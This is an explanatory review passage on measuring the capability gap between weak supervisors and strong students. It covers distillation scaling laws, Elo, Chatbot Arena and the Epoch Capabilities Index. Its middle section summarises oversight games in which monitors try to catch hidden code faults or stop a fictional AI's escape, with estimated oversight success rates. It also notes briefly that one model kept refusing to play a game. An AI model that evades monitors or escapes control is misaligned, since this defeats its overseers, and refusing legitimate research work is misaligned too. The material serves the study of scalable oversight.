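Distillation during pretraining differs from fine-tuning on weak labels in several ways. The student starts with random weights, so it has no earlier knowledge for the teacher to draw out. It receives a full set of probabilities at every position in billions of tokens of text, whereas OpenAI's chess students learned from 50,000 labelled puzzles. The correct answers also need no labelling, because the text shows which token came next.

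### Teacher loss as the measure

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on English web pages. The student models learned only from the teacher's next-token probabilities, not from the actual next token.

Busbridge and colleagues separated the teacher's size from its training data by training several teachers at each of four compute budgets, between 3 × 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ operations. Within each budget, the teachers ranged from small models trained on many tokens to large models trained on few. Each teacher then taught students of fixed size on a fixed amount of text. When the researchers plotted the students' losses against the teachers' losses, the results from all four budgets formed one smooth curve. They conclude that a teacher's size and token count affect the student only through the teacher's loss.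 Teacher loss is therefore the best of the three measures for predicting a student's loss.

They fitted a law to nearly 700 runs, which it matches to within about 1%:

L_S = L_T + M × (A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ)ᵍ

M = L_T^(−c) × [1 + (L_T / (d × L_O))^(1/f)]^(−h × f)

L_S is the student's loss, L_T the teacher's loss, N the student's parameter count and D the number of tokens in distillation. L_O is the loss the same student would reach after ordinary training on the same number of tokens, so it corresponds to the strong ceiling. The other letters, except M, are fitted constants. The last bracket in the first line shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, and the student's loss moves closer to the teacher's. M grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to copy.

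All the law's constants are positive, so it always predicts a higher loss for the student than for its teacher, yet some of the actual students beat smaller teachers. A law can be accurate to 1% and still miss gains this small, but then it can't predict PGR, which depends on them.

### The capacity gap

Distillation researchers use "capacity gap" for cases where a stronger teacher produces a worse student. Suppose a teacher's loss falls from 2.6 to 2.4, while the amount the law adds to get the student's loss rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The student still improves, from 2.7 to 2.6. If the teacher's loss then falls to 2.3 and the added amount rises to 0.35, the student's loss rises to 2.65.

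Earlier work mostly described the gap between teacher and student as a difference in size. Busbridge and colleagues define it as a difference in learning capacity, which covers both the functions a model can represent and how well training finds them. In a small synthetic test, they fixed a large teacher's size and varied only its training data. Past some point, training the teacher on more data made its smaller student worse. In their scaling law, the behaviour changes where the ratio L_T/L_O reaches the constant d. This ratio compares the teacher with the student's own ceiling, the same two models that define the accuracy gap in PGR.

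The name "capacity gap" can be misleading. The gap hurts students whose teacher is too far ahead of them, so it isn't evidence that a weak supervisor fails when the student is far ahead.

### The amount of teacher-labelled data

Busbridge and colleagues also varied the amount of distillation data, from 8 billion to 512 billion tokens, for students larger than their teachers. The students had lower loss than their teachers only when the data was limited. With more data, their loss rose again until it matched their teachers'.

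Their explanation is that a larger student can represent everything its smaller teacher does, so with enough examples of the teacher's output it will become a copy of the teacher. Burns and colleagues expected the same of a student trained on unlimited weak labels. The argument explains why the advantage disappears but not, as Busbridge and colleagues acknowledge, how the student gets ahead in the first place.

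The same two models can therefore have a positive PGR or a PGR of zero depending on how much text the teacher labels, even though their parameter counts, compute and losses before distillation are identical. A graph of PGR against any measure of the gap is hard to interpret unless it also gives the number of labels.

### Student and teacher sizes at 50 billion tokens

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, let students learn from the text and the teacher together:

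loss = (1 − w) × loss on the actual next token + w × mismatch with the teacher's probabilities

They tried six values of w between 0.2 and 1 and reported the best one for each type of test. The models had 0.7, 1.7, 3.8 or 8.0 billion parameters, shared the same general architecture, and all trained on educational web pages. These parameter counts include embeddings, which Busbridge and colleagues leave out. Without embeddings, the largest model would be about 16 times the size of the smallest, instead of 11 times.

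In one set of runs, every teacher and student trained on 50 billion tokens, so only size varied. The table shows how much the 8.0B student improved over ordinary pretraining on the same text. "In-domain" is perplexity on more pages from the training source, "out-of-distribution" is perplexity averaged over 11 other collections of text, and "downstream" is accuracy averaged over 15 multiple-choice tests.

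| Teacher | In-domain | Out-of-distribution | Downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B | −3.2% | +1.4% | −0.3% |
| 1.7B | −1.9% | +3.4% | +0.6% |
| 3.8B | −0.6% | +4.8% | +1.8% |
| 8.0B | +0.8% | +7.1% | +3.1% |

Every smaller teacher made the 8.0B student worse on in-domain text, and the smallest hurt it most. With the 0.7B teacher, the in-domain result fell steadily as the student grew, from +0.1% for a 0.7B student to −3.2% for the 8.0B one. On out-of-distribution text, every smaller teacher helped.

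These percentages compare the student with its ceiling, so they measure something different from PGR. Ordinary pretraining gives the 8.0B model an in-domain perplexity of 9.0. Adding the 0.7B teacher raises this to about 9.3, which is far better than the teacher's own 14.9. PGR calculated from perplexity is about 0.95 with this teacher and with the 1.7B and 3.8B teachers. These high values aren't surprising, since all three runs put 80% of the weight on the actual next token.

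The downstream gains from smaller teachers are weak evidence. Lu and Liu pretrained two 3.8B models on 50 billion tokens with different random seeds, and the models averaged 42.9% and 42.2% on these tests, a relative difference of 1.7%. Most of the gains from smaller teachers are no larger than that, and picking the best of six weights makes small gains more likely by chance. The two models had nearly identical perplexities, so the out-of-distribution gains are more convincing.

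Those gains can be concentrated in a few domains, though. When the 0.7B teacher helped the 1.7B student, out-of-distribution perplexity improved by 1.6% on average, but nearly four-fifths of that came from two code datasets and one mathematics dataset. On Wikipedia articles and general web pages, the improvement was 0.5% or less.

Lu and Liu looked at individual tokens to see why a teacher can both help and hurt. They counted a model as right if the actual next token was among its ten most likely predictions. Compared with ordinary pretraining, the student's perplexity was 30% to 40% better on tokens where only the teacher was right, and 55% to 65% worse on tokens where only the ordinarily trained 1.7B model was right. Each group made up only a few per cent of the tokens. As with overlapping errors in fine-tuning, a teacher can be useful if it correctly predicts tokens that the student would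 otherwise get wrong, even if it is less accurate overall.

### Students trained only on a weak teacher's predictions

When w is 1, the student gets no correct answers, which is closer to a weak-to-strong experiment. Lu and Liu tested this setting with the 1.7B student and teachers trained on 10 billion to 300 billion tokens. The next table shows in-domain perplexities for the 0.7B teacher. The student's figures are calculated from the percentage changes Lu and Liu report, and the ceiling is the student's perplexity of 12.17 from ordinary pretraining.

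| Teacher's training tokens | Teacher | Student, teacher only | PGR | Student, best mix with real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 21.21 | 20.53 | 0.08 | 12.52 |
| 30 billion | 16.25 | 16.02 | 0.06 | 12.32 |
| 50 billion | 14.91 | 14.82 | 0.03 | 12.21 |
| 80 billion | 14.01 | 14.09 | −0.05 | 12.16 |
| 100 billion | 13.67 | 13.85 | −0.12 | 12.13 |
| 300 billion | 12.49 | 13.02 | −1.66 | 12.06 |

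The parameter gap is the same in every row, but the student's perplexity ranges from 13 to over 20. It is always within 5% of the teacher's, as expected from a law whose first term is the teacher's loss. PGR is slightly positive for the least trained teachers and negative for the most trained ones. The last value looks very poor mainly because the teacher was only 0.32 points from the ceiling.

The out-of-distribution benefit also disappears without real text. The student did worse on all three types of test when it was trained only on the 0.7B teacher's predictions than after ordinary pretraining, no matter how many tokens the teacher had been trained on. The weak teachers' predictions were a useful supplement to correct answers in this study, but the results don't suggest that these predictions could replace correct answers.

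### Teachers with the same loss and different training

Lu and Liu's 24 teachers cover four sizes at six token counts, so they also allow a direct test of teacher loss. Three of them reached nearly the same in-domain perplexity with different combinations of size and token count. The table shows how much each improved the 1.7B student over ordinary pretraining, using the best mix with real text.

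| Teacher | Training tokens | Teacher's perplexity | In-domain | Out-of-distribution | Downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 300 billion | 10.2 | +3.3% | +7.6% | +4.3% |
| 3.8B | 50 billion | 10.3 | +3.0% | +6.1% | +3.4% |
| 8.0B | 30 billion | 10.0 | +3.2% | +5.4% | +4.3% |

The in-domain gains are almost equal, which agrees with the law that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to in-domain outcomes alone. The out-of-distribution gains are larger for teachers that saw more tokens. The same pattern holds for three weaker teachers with perplexities between 12.1 and 12.8. The student's out-of-distribution perplexity improved by 4.4% with a 0.7B teacher trained on 300 billion tokens, 3.5% with a 1.7B teacher trained on 50 billion, and 1.6% with an 8.0B teacher trained on 10 billion.

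Lu and Liu think that a teacher trained on more tokens has covered more of the variety in the data. But among teachers with equal loss, those trained on more tokens are necessarily smaller, so a closer match in size could also explain the difference. Within one recipe, size and tokens together determine loss, so an experimenter who holds one of the three constant cannot vary another without changing the third.

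With teacher size held fixed, more training tokens always increased the out-of-distribution gain for the 0.7B and 1.7B teachers, apart from small fluctuations on the downstream tests. For the 8.0B teacher, the gain rose to 8.9% at 100 billion tokens and fell to 7.2% at 300 billion. So teacher loss predicts the in-domain result well, but size, tokens or loss alone isn't enough to predict the out-of-distribution and downstream results.

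### Fine-tuning students from different stages of pretraining

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of student pretraining in weak-to-strong experiments. They used existing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, rather than pretraining new models. The students were 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and the supervisors were Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B. The task was reward modelling, with one dataset of judgements about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. For each student, they trained a linear probe on the unchanged pretrained network, using the weak labels for one pass through the data.

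Students from the earliest checkpoints, including the first 15 for Pythia, did worse than their supervisors. As pretraining continued, student accuracy rose past the supervisor's and then levelled off, with some fluctuation between checkpoints. Yao and colleagues averaged their main results over five random seeds and found a similar pattern in both model families.

The student always had about seven times as many parameters as its supervisor, so a parameter axis would put all these results at a single point. Compute separates them better. Since the Pythia models all trained on the same number of tokens, the 6.9B model needed about a seventh of its run to use as much compute as the finished 1B model. With that finished model as supervisor, the first 15 students had all used less compute than the supervisor. Later in training, the compute gap kept growing after accuracy had stopped improving,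 so compute is a poor guide to the capability gap at that stage.

PGR can be very misleading for early checkpoints, since a barely pretrained model may do worse than its supervisor even when trained on correct labels. Suppose the supervisor scores 65%, the student 55% and the ceiling 60%. PGR is then −10 divided by −5, or 2, which looks like a great success. Yao and colleagues avoid this by plotting the student's accuracy beside the supervisor's.

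The accuracy of a separate linear probe on the same checkpoint predicted the student's accuracy better than pretraining loss did. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, probe accuracy explained about 90% of the variance in student accuracy (R² ≈ 0.90). This is not very surprising, because the students were also linear probes, so a probe trained on correct labels is almost the same as the strong ceiling. The result still shows that pretraining loss is an incomplete guide to how well a model will do on a particular task.

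### What carries over to fine-tuning on weak labels

A weak supervisor labels one narrow task, so loss on general text can't simply replace the accuracy gap. The closest equivalent to teacher loss is the supervisor's cross-entropy on that task's correct answers, which experimenters can calculate from the probabilities the supervisor already produces. Cross-entropy also distinguishes a supervisor that is confidently wrong from one that is wrong but unsure, even when both have the same accuracy.

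The effect of data quantity probably carries over to pretrained students, though they start with some knowledge of the task and might need more labels before they become copies of the supervisor. None of the three studies measured how many more, so a trend found with 50,000 labels may not hold with 5 million.

Lu and Liu's gains from mixing in real text don't carry over to tasks without known answers. Pretraining might partly substitute for correct answers by giving the student independent information that conflicts with wrong labels. Barely pretrained students failed under Yao and colleagues' supervisors, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

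A set of base models like Lu and Liu's would allow a more direct test. An experimenter could fine-tune the three models with perplexities near 10 on labels from the same weak supervisor. If the fine-tuned models reached the same accuracy, loss would be a good measure of the strong model's side of the gap. If they didn't, adding models of the same size trained on different numbers of tokens would help show whether size or training data was responsible.

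## Elo and other general-capability ratings as the gap

Loss on held-out text is a good common measure when researchers pretrain all the models themselves and test them on the same text. It is much less useful for comparing a finished chat assistant with a reasoning model from another company. General ratings allow such comparisons by combining a model's results against many opponents, or on many tests, into one number.

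### What an Elo difference means

The Elo system predicts a player's score in a game, where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

For a player 400 points behind, the exponent is 1, so the expected score is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. The expected score is 24% for a player 200 points behind and 1% for one 800 points behind. Every extra 400 points multiplies the odds against the weaker player by ten.

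The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so a 200-point gap gives the same prediction whether it separates two beginners or two grandmasters. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling every rating and replacing the 400 with 800. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of classical chess, therefore treats the scale's location and unit as conventions. It also notes that rating differences stay the same if every player improves by the same amount.

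The meaning of a gap also depends on what counts as a win. On Chatbot Arena, a model wins when a user prefers its answer, so a 400-point gap means users would favour the weaker model's answer about 9% of the time. We can't infer from this how often the weaker model would label a science question correctly.

### Four games between an overseer and a stronger model

Engels and colleagues measured broad competence and skill at oversight separately. They had language models play games in which one side, the overseer, tries to stop the other from getting away with something. (They call the overseer the Guard and the overseen model the Houdini.) There were four games:

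- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly working against them.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is defending the correct answer.
- In Backdoor Code, a reviewer checks a program for a hidden fault that another model may have added.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI at a fictional company from escaping, in a story that a third model narrates and adjudicates.

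Each of the 14 models played both overseer and overseen model. For each game, Engels and colleagues recorded how often each overseer beat each overseen model, then found the ratings that best reproduced these win rates under the Elo formula. This gave every model two domain Elos per game, one for each role. Two of the games had only 13 models, because Claude 3.5 Haiku kept refusing to play Wargames and Gemini Pro was no longer available through the experimenters' provider when they ran Debate.

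The general Elo scores are Chatbot Arena ratings, which ran from 1103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1377 for ChatGPT-4o. These ratings often don't correspond to parameter counts. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 72B were only five points apart (1192 and 1187), although the Qwen model has eight times as many parameters. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.3 70B are the same size, but the newer model was rated 48 points higher.

None of the games involves training a student on a supervisor's labels, so they don't produce a PGR. Engels and colleagues note that one could treat fine-tuning on weak labels as another game and calculate domain Elos for it, but leave this to future work.

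### From general Elo to domain Elo

Engels and colleagues expected a model's skill at a game to depend on its general Elo, g, in three stages:

- domain Elo = E₁ if g is at or below g₁
- domain Elo = E₁ + m × (g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂
- domain Elo = E₂ if g is at or above g₂

Models with a general Elo below g₁ are too weak to play the game, so small improvements in general ability make no difference. Models above g₂ already play as well as the game allows. Between these thresholds, each extra point of general Elo adds m points of domain Elo. If m = 1, a 100-point lead on Chatbot Arena becomes a 100-point lead in the game.

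They first tested this on a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding one to four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and the results showed both plateaus with a rising section between them. Some models with low Arena ratings did not fit the curve well. Engels and colleagues suggest that these ratings may partly reflect what Arena users like rather than how capable the models are.

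For each oversight game, Engels and colleagues compared a straight line with versions that had a plateau at one end or both, using a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters. The best fit didn't always have both plateaus, and the fitted lines differed considerably between games.

| Game | Overseer's domain Elo as general Elo rises | Overseen model's domain Elo as general Elo rises |
|---|---|---|
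| Mafia | Rises, with the steeper slope | Rises |
| Debate | Rises | Stays flat |
| Backdoor Code | Rises only slightly | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | Rises | Stays mostly flat |

The line in Debate is probably flat because both debaters are the overseen model, so a more capable model argues better for both the right answer and the wrong one. Engels and colleagues found similar patterns on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth set neither role improved much with general Elo.

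In Backdoor Code, more capable models more often produced a program that met the game's technical requirements. Among programs that met them, reviewers were no more likely to miss the fault when a more capable model had written the program. Domain Elo depends only on who wins, so it combines the ability to meet the requirements with the ability to hide a fault. The steep line therefore doesn't show that more capable models are better at hiding one.

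### Why the overseer's own level matters

On the sloped parts of the two lines, the domain gap follows from simple subtraction. Let the overseer have general Elo g and the overseen model g + Δ, where Δ is the general gap. Their domain Elos are

overseer: a + m × g

overseen model: b + n × (g + Δ)

where a and b are the intercepts and m and n the slopes. The domain gap, the overseen model's rating minus the overseer's, is then

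domain gap = (b − a) + n × Δ + (n − m) × g

The last term contains the overseer's own general Elo and disappears only if the two slopes are equal. If the slopes differ, the same general gap gives a different domain gap at each level of the overseer's general Elo.

Suppose two models with a general Elo of 1100 play each other, and the overseer has a domain Elo 100 points higher than the other model's. The table shows what happens when the overseen model's general Elo is instead 200 points above the overseer's, first with the overseer at 1100 and then at 1300.

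| Overseer's slope | Overseen model's slope | Overseer at 1100 | Overseer at 1300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Domain gap 100, overseer wins 36% | Domain gap 100, overseer wins 36% |
| 0.5 | 1 | Domain gap 100, overseer wins 36% | Domain gap 200, overseer wins 24% |
| 1 | 0.5 | Domain gap 0, overseer wins 50% | Domain gap −100, overseer wins 64% |

The general gap is 200 points in all six cases, but the overseer's chance of winning ranges from 24% to 64%. The second row resembles Backdoor Code, where the overseen model's slope is steeper, and the third resembles Mafia.

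If the overseen model's line is flat, n is zero, so the general gap drops out of the equation and the domain gap depends only on how good the overseer is. The line is nearly flat in Debate and Wargames, so in those games general Elo is informative about the overseer but provides little information about the model it oversees.

The plateaus can also hide a general gap. If both models already play a game as well as possible, making the overseen model more capable doesn't change either domain rating. A general gap of 50 points would then produce the same win rate as a gap of 500.

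### Success rates at a 400-point gap

Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the target model were 400 general Elo points above the first overseer. The estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Wargames estimate is only coincidentally close to the 9% that the Elo formula gives for a 400-point deficit, because the formula predicts game results from domain Elo, not general Elo.

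Some of these estimates are for a chain of games rather than a single one. Engels and colleagues considered what they call nested scalable oversight, in which the first overseer checks a slightly stronger model, that model checks a stronger one, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. They calculated it for different numbers of steps and reported the best result. The first overseer's chance in a direct contest with the target would be no higher than these figures, and could be lower.

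The number of steps affects the overseer's chance of success. In an example using illustrative values from the paper, both slopes are 1, the general gap is 500 and the domain gap is 300. With one step, the overseer wins 15% of the time. With two steps, each game has a general gap of 250 and a domain gap of 50, because a model in the overseen role is 200 domain points weaker than an overseer with the same general Elo. The overseer wins each game 43% of the time, so it wins both 18% of the time. With three steps, the chance of winning every game falls to 16% because the extra game adds another opportunity to fail.

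Widening the general gap can make oversight easier if the domain gap stays the same. If the general gap in this example were 800 instead of 500, the best chain would have four steps and a 52% chance of success. The target would be as hard to beat as before, but models at each intermediate level would be much weaker in the overseen role, so the early steps would be easier. Someone looking only at the general gap would expect the second case to be harder.

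All four estimates also extrapolate beyond the data. The models' general Elos span 274 points, so no overseer faced a model 400 points above it. A target 400 points above even the weakest model tested would be rated 1503, which is 126 points above the strongest. Engels and colleagues assume that the fitted lines continue without a plateau. That might be reasonable over a short distance, but 14 models can't show where a plateau would begin.

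Debate's 51.7% success rate looks much better than the figures for the other games largely because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. The rate is only slightly better than guessing and doesn't show that debate would allow effective oversight across a 400-point gap.

The floor at 50% also fits badly with the Elo formula, which predicts that a player's win rate falls towards zero as its opponent gets further ahead. A judge can always guess, so the formula would underestimate how often a judge with a very large deficit in domain Elo is right.

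Debate also has an information gap, which general Elo doesn't measure. Some of the question sets ask about a long text that the judge isn't allowed to read. Engels and colleagues withheld the text to imitate real situations in which an overseer has less information than the model it oversees. If a judge does badly on these questions, the cause could be its lower ability or the missing text. Having the same judge decide the same debates with and without the text would help separate the two.

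### Objections to Chatbot Arena ratings

The general Elos in this study are only as reliable as Chatbot Arena's ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited 243 models from 42 developers on the site. Several of these researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper.

One of their main objections is that the site let developers privately test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the one they preferred. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. Each version's rating includes some luck, so the highest of 27 ratings tends to overstate how good that version is.

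The size of the effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives two different figures, a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and one of about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in.

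A gain of 100 points would raise a model's expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to 64%, while a gain of 11 would raise it to less than 52%. An 11-point error would therefore hardly matter when measuring a gap, but a 100-point error would be more than a third of the range of general Elos in the oversight games.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as distortion. If the private versions differ in ability, choosing the one with the highest score partly selects a better model, and LMArena considers helping developers do this a benefit. A higher rating that reflects a better model doesn't distort the gap, but only if the experimenter uses the version that earned the rating. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard is the one customers can use.

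Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052. LMArena replied that the difference is statistical noise, since the confidence intervals overlap. That is correct, because each interval extends roughly 20 points either way. A 17-point gap between two different models with similar intervals would therefore be weak evidence that one is better. The intervals in Engels and colleagues' study were mostly much narrower, at 3 to 6 points either way, so noise in the votes was not a major problem there.

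A systematic preference among voters would be more serious, because more votes wouldn't remove it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data from the site and Google received 19.2%. The companies could use this data to learn what the site's users ask and prefer. In an experiment, adding Arena data to a model's fine-tuning raised its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena points out that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that the model's rating on the site itself would rise.

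If training on Arena data raises ratings more than general ability, some of the measured gaps in the oversight games are wider than the real gaps in ability. The four models with the highest general Elos in that study were all from OpenAI and Google, while most of the models near the bottom were Meta's. It isn't known whether this affected the results.

Random errors in general Elo would affect the fitted lines more predictably, by flattening them. The 14 ratings have a standard deviation of about 80 points. If they were typically off from true general ability by 30 points, the fitted slopes would be about 14% too low, and with errors of 50 points they would be nearly 40% too low. The difference between the overseer's slope and the overseen model's slope would shrink by the same proportion, so domain gaps would seem to depend less on the overseer's level than they do.

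The rating gap between an old model and a new one may also be unreliable. Chatbot Arena began with Elo ratings but now fits all its ratings together using the Bradley–Terry model, which can rate two models that have never been compared directly if enough comparisons with other models connect them. Singh and colleagues found that the site had stopped or almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to users, usually without announcing it. A retired weak supervisor and a new strong student may therefore be connected only by a long chain of comparisons, made in periods when users were asking different questions.

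LMArena said it would mark retired models clearly. If more than 10 versions of a new model had been in private testing at once, it also planned to label the model's rating provisional until the model had received another 2,000 votes after release. These changes make a published rating easier to interpret, but the rating still measures which answers people prefer.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

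Ho and colleagues use benchmark scores instead of votes. Their S-shaped curve has the same form as the Elo formula, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, just as a chess player should solve half the puzzles that match their own rating.

The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It can still compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models share benchmarks with both. It estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark.

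On the paper's original capability scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The index puts GPT-5 well ahead of GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 was probably trained with more compute.

The published version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to these two. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. By September, Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra listed its score as 167. A supervisor as capable as GPT-5 would be 17 points behind the leading model.

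*Frontier Lag* (2026) compared four pairs of models from the same family and tier that were one major generation apart, such as Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4. The pairs differed by 9.9 to 16.3 points, with an average of about 12. A 17-point gap would then be nearly one and a half generations, though four pairs are a small sample.

A 10-point gap should represent the same difference in capability from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150, but not necessarily the same difference in accuracy. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Accuracy rises more steeply with capability on ARC-AGI.

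| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A supervisor rated 140 and a strong model rated 150 would have an accuracy gap of 20 points on WeirdML and 47 points on ARC-AGI. Accuracy would make the capability gap look more than twice as large on ARC-AGI, even though the two models are the same.

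Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds results, so a model's score can shift even if nobody has retested it. An experimenter who reports a gap in ECI points should therefore give the date of the scores. *Frontier Lag*, for example, uses a saved copy from April 2026.

### Effective compute on the same scale

Ho and colleagues' work also gives a rough idea of how much capability separates two models across the four orders of magnitude of effective compute in Burns and colleagues' plan. They estimate k, the capability gained per unit of log compute, at 0.168. A 10,000-fold difference in effective compute would then be worth

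0.168 × ln(10,000) ≈ 1.55

units on their original scale. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4, so this is about one and a half times the difference between those two models.

The estimate is rough because k is an average over three generations of Llama models, with four models each. The separate values range from 0.12 to 0.20, which give estimates of 1.1 to 1.8 times the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The estimate also assumes that k stays constant over four orders of magnitude, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test.

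### Saturated benchmarks and specialised models

On ARC-AGI's curve, raising a score from 50% to 51% takes about 0.2 ECI points, while raising it from 98% to 99% takes more than 3. If the index relied on that test alone, a few errors in the benchmark's answer key could therefore change a strong model's apparent capability by several points.

Epoch AI reduces the problem by combining easy and hard tests and leaving out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. But the hardest tests are often new and have few high scores yet. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these tests, because most of the available scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. The ratings of the most capable models depend heavily on these tests, so the rating at the top of a wide gap is likely to be less certain than ratings in the middle of the scale.

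A very weak supervisor and a very strong student may share no informative test, because the supervisor scores near zero or at chance on the new tests and the student gets nearly everything right on the old ones. The index can then measure the gap only through models of intermediate capability. The original Elo formula has the same difficulty with players so far apart that one always wins.

A reader commenting on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* objected that the index left out models from before 2023. The reader thought including older, saturated benchmarks would show whether the method can adapt when today's tests become too easy. The omission matters especially for weak-to-strong research, because supervisors are often much less capable than any recent commercial model.

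A single score also hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. If a Claude model supervised a Gemini model, the difference in their general scores would probably overstate the gap on coding tasks and understate it on tasks with images.

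Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which are closer to the domain Elos in the oversight games. A model with a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as expected for a model with a general score of 160, even if its own general score is 155. For an experiment on mathematics problems, the gap between two mathematics scores would usually be more relevant than the general gap. The subject scores are less precise, however, because they depend on fewer tests, with a minimum of two per subject.

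Developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks, much as they can adapt them to Arena voters. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models target benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models do. If so, the true gap between an open supervisor and a closed student would be wider than the index shows.

### Time horizons and ratios

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of tasks a model can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Since horizons are durations, the gap between two models is most naturally expressed as a ratio. If the supervisor's horizon is 5 minutes and the student's is 80 minutes, the gap is 16-fold, or four doublings.

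Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predict the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). In their formula, each unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40, so the 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5 correspond to about a 48-fold difference in horizon. The estimated 1.55 units for four orders of magnitude of effective compute would correspond to a factor of around 300, but this figure combines two uncertain relationships, and the range for k alone gives factors from about 60 to 900.

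When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 ECI points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon, so the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would be about four doublings. This relationship may not hold in future, and measuring a horizon requires tasks long enough that the stronger model fails about half of them.

A ratio of horizons is easier to picture than a difference in index points, but we can't tell from it whether the weaker model could judge the stronger one's work. Checking a solution can take much less time than producing it. A supervisor with a one-hour horizon might be able to check some tasks that take people a day, but not others that take two hours.

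### Rating a supervisor and a student

Weak-to-strong studies do not yet seem to report their supervisors' and students' scores on an index of this kind. *Frontier Lag* measures gaps in ECI points, but between the models in academic papers and the best models available at the time.

One practical obstacle is that Epoch AI concentrates on models that might be at the frontier. The 0.5-billion-parameter models that often act as weak supervisors are far below that, and strong students usually have no published score either. But an experimenter could estimate both models' capabilities by testing them on benchmarks whose difficulty and slope are already known. Rearranging the S-shaped curve gives

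capability = difficulty + ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. If the supervisor scores 25% on ARC-AGI and the strong model scores 72%, their estimated capabilities are 140.2 and 149.9. If they score 39% and 59% on WeirdML, the estimates are 139.8 and 150.0. The estimated capability gap is about 10 points on both tests, even though the accuracy gap is 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 20 on WeirdML. Estimates for actual models wouldn't agree this closely across tests, and the amount of disagreement would show how well one number describes the pair.

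The tests have to be suitably difficult for both models. They also have to suit a base model, which may do badly because it doesn't follow the instructions, even if it has the relevant knowledge. Including a few worked examples in the prompt, or briefly fine-tuning the model on the test format, would reduce this problem. Otherwise, the index could place the strong student below a chat model that it would easily outperform after fine-tuning.

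A human supervisor could be rated in the same way, since people can take benchmarks and act as judges or monitors in oversight games. But a single number might describe people poorly, because some tests that are easy for people are hard for models, and vice versa. Domain ratings based on the task itself would avoid part of that problem, if somebody can tell who was right.

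## What mathematical models take a stronger student to be

Theorists have to state exactly what advantage the student has over its supervisor, because their proofs depend on it, whereas experimenters can report a gap in compute, accuracy or Elo without explaining why the student should do better. Recent papers define this advantage in different ways, and in some of them the student isn't larger than its supervisor.

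Most of these papers study regression, in which a model predicts a number. A model's error is then the average squared difference between its predictions and the correct numbers.

### Better pretrained features

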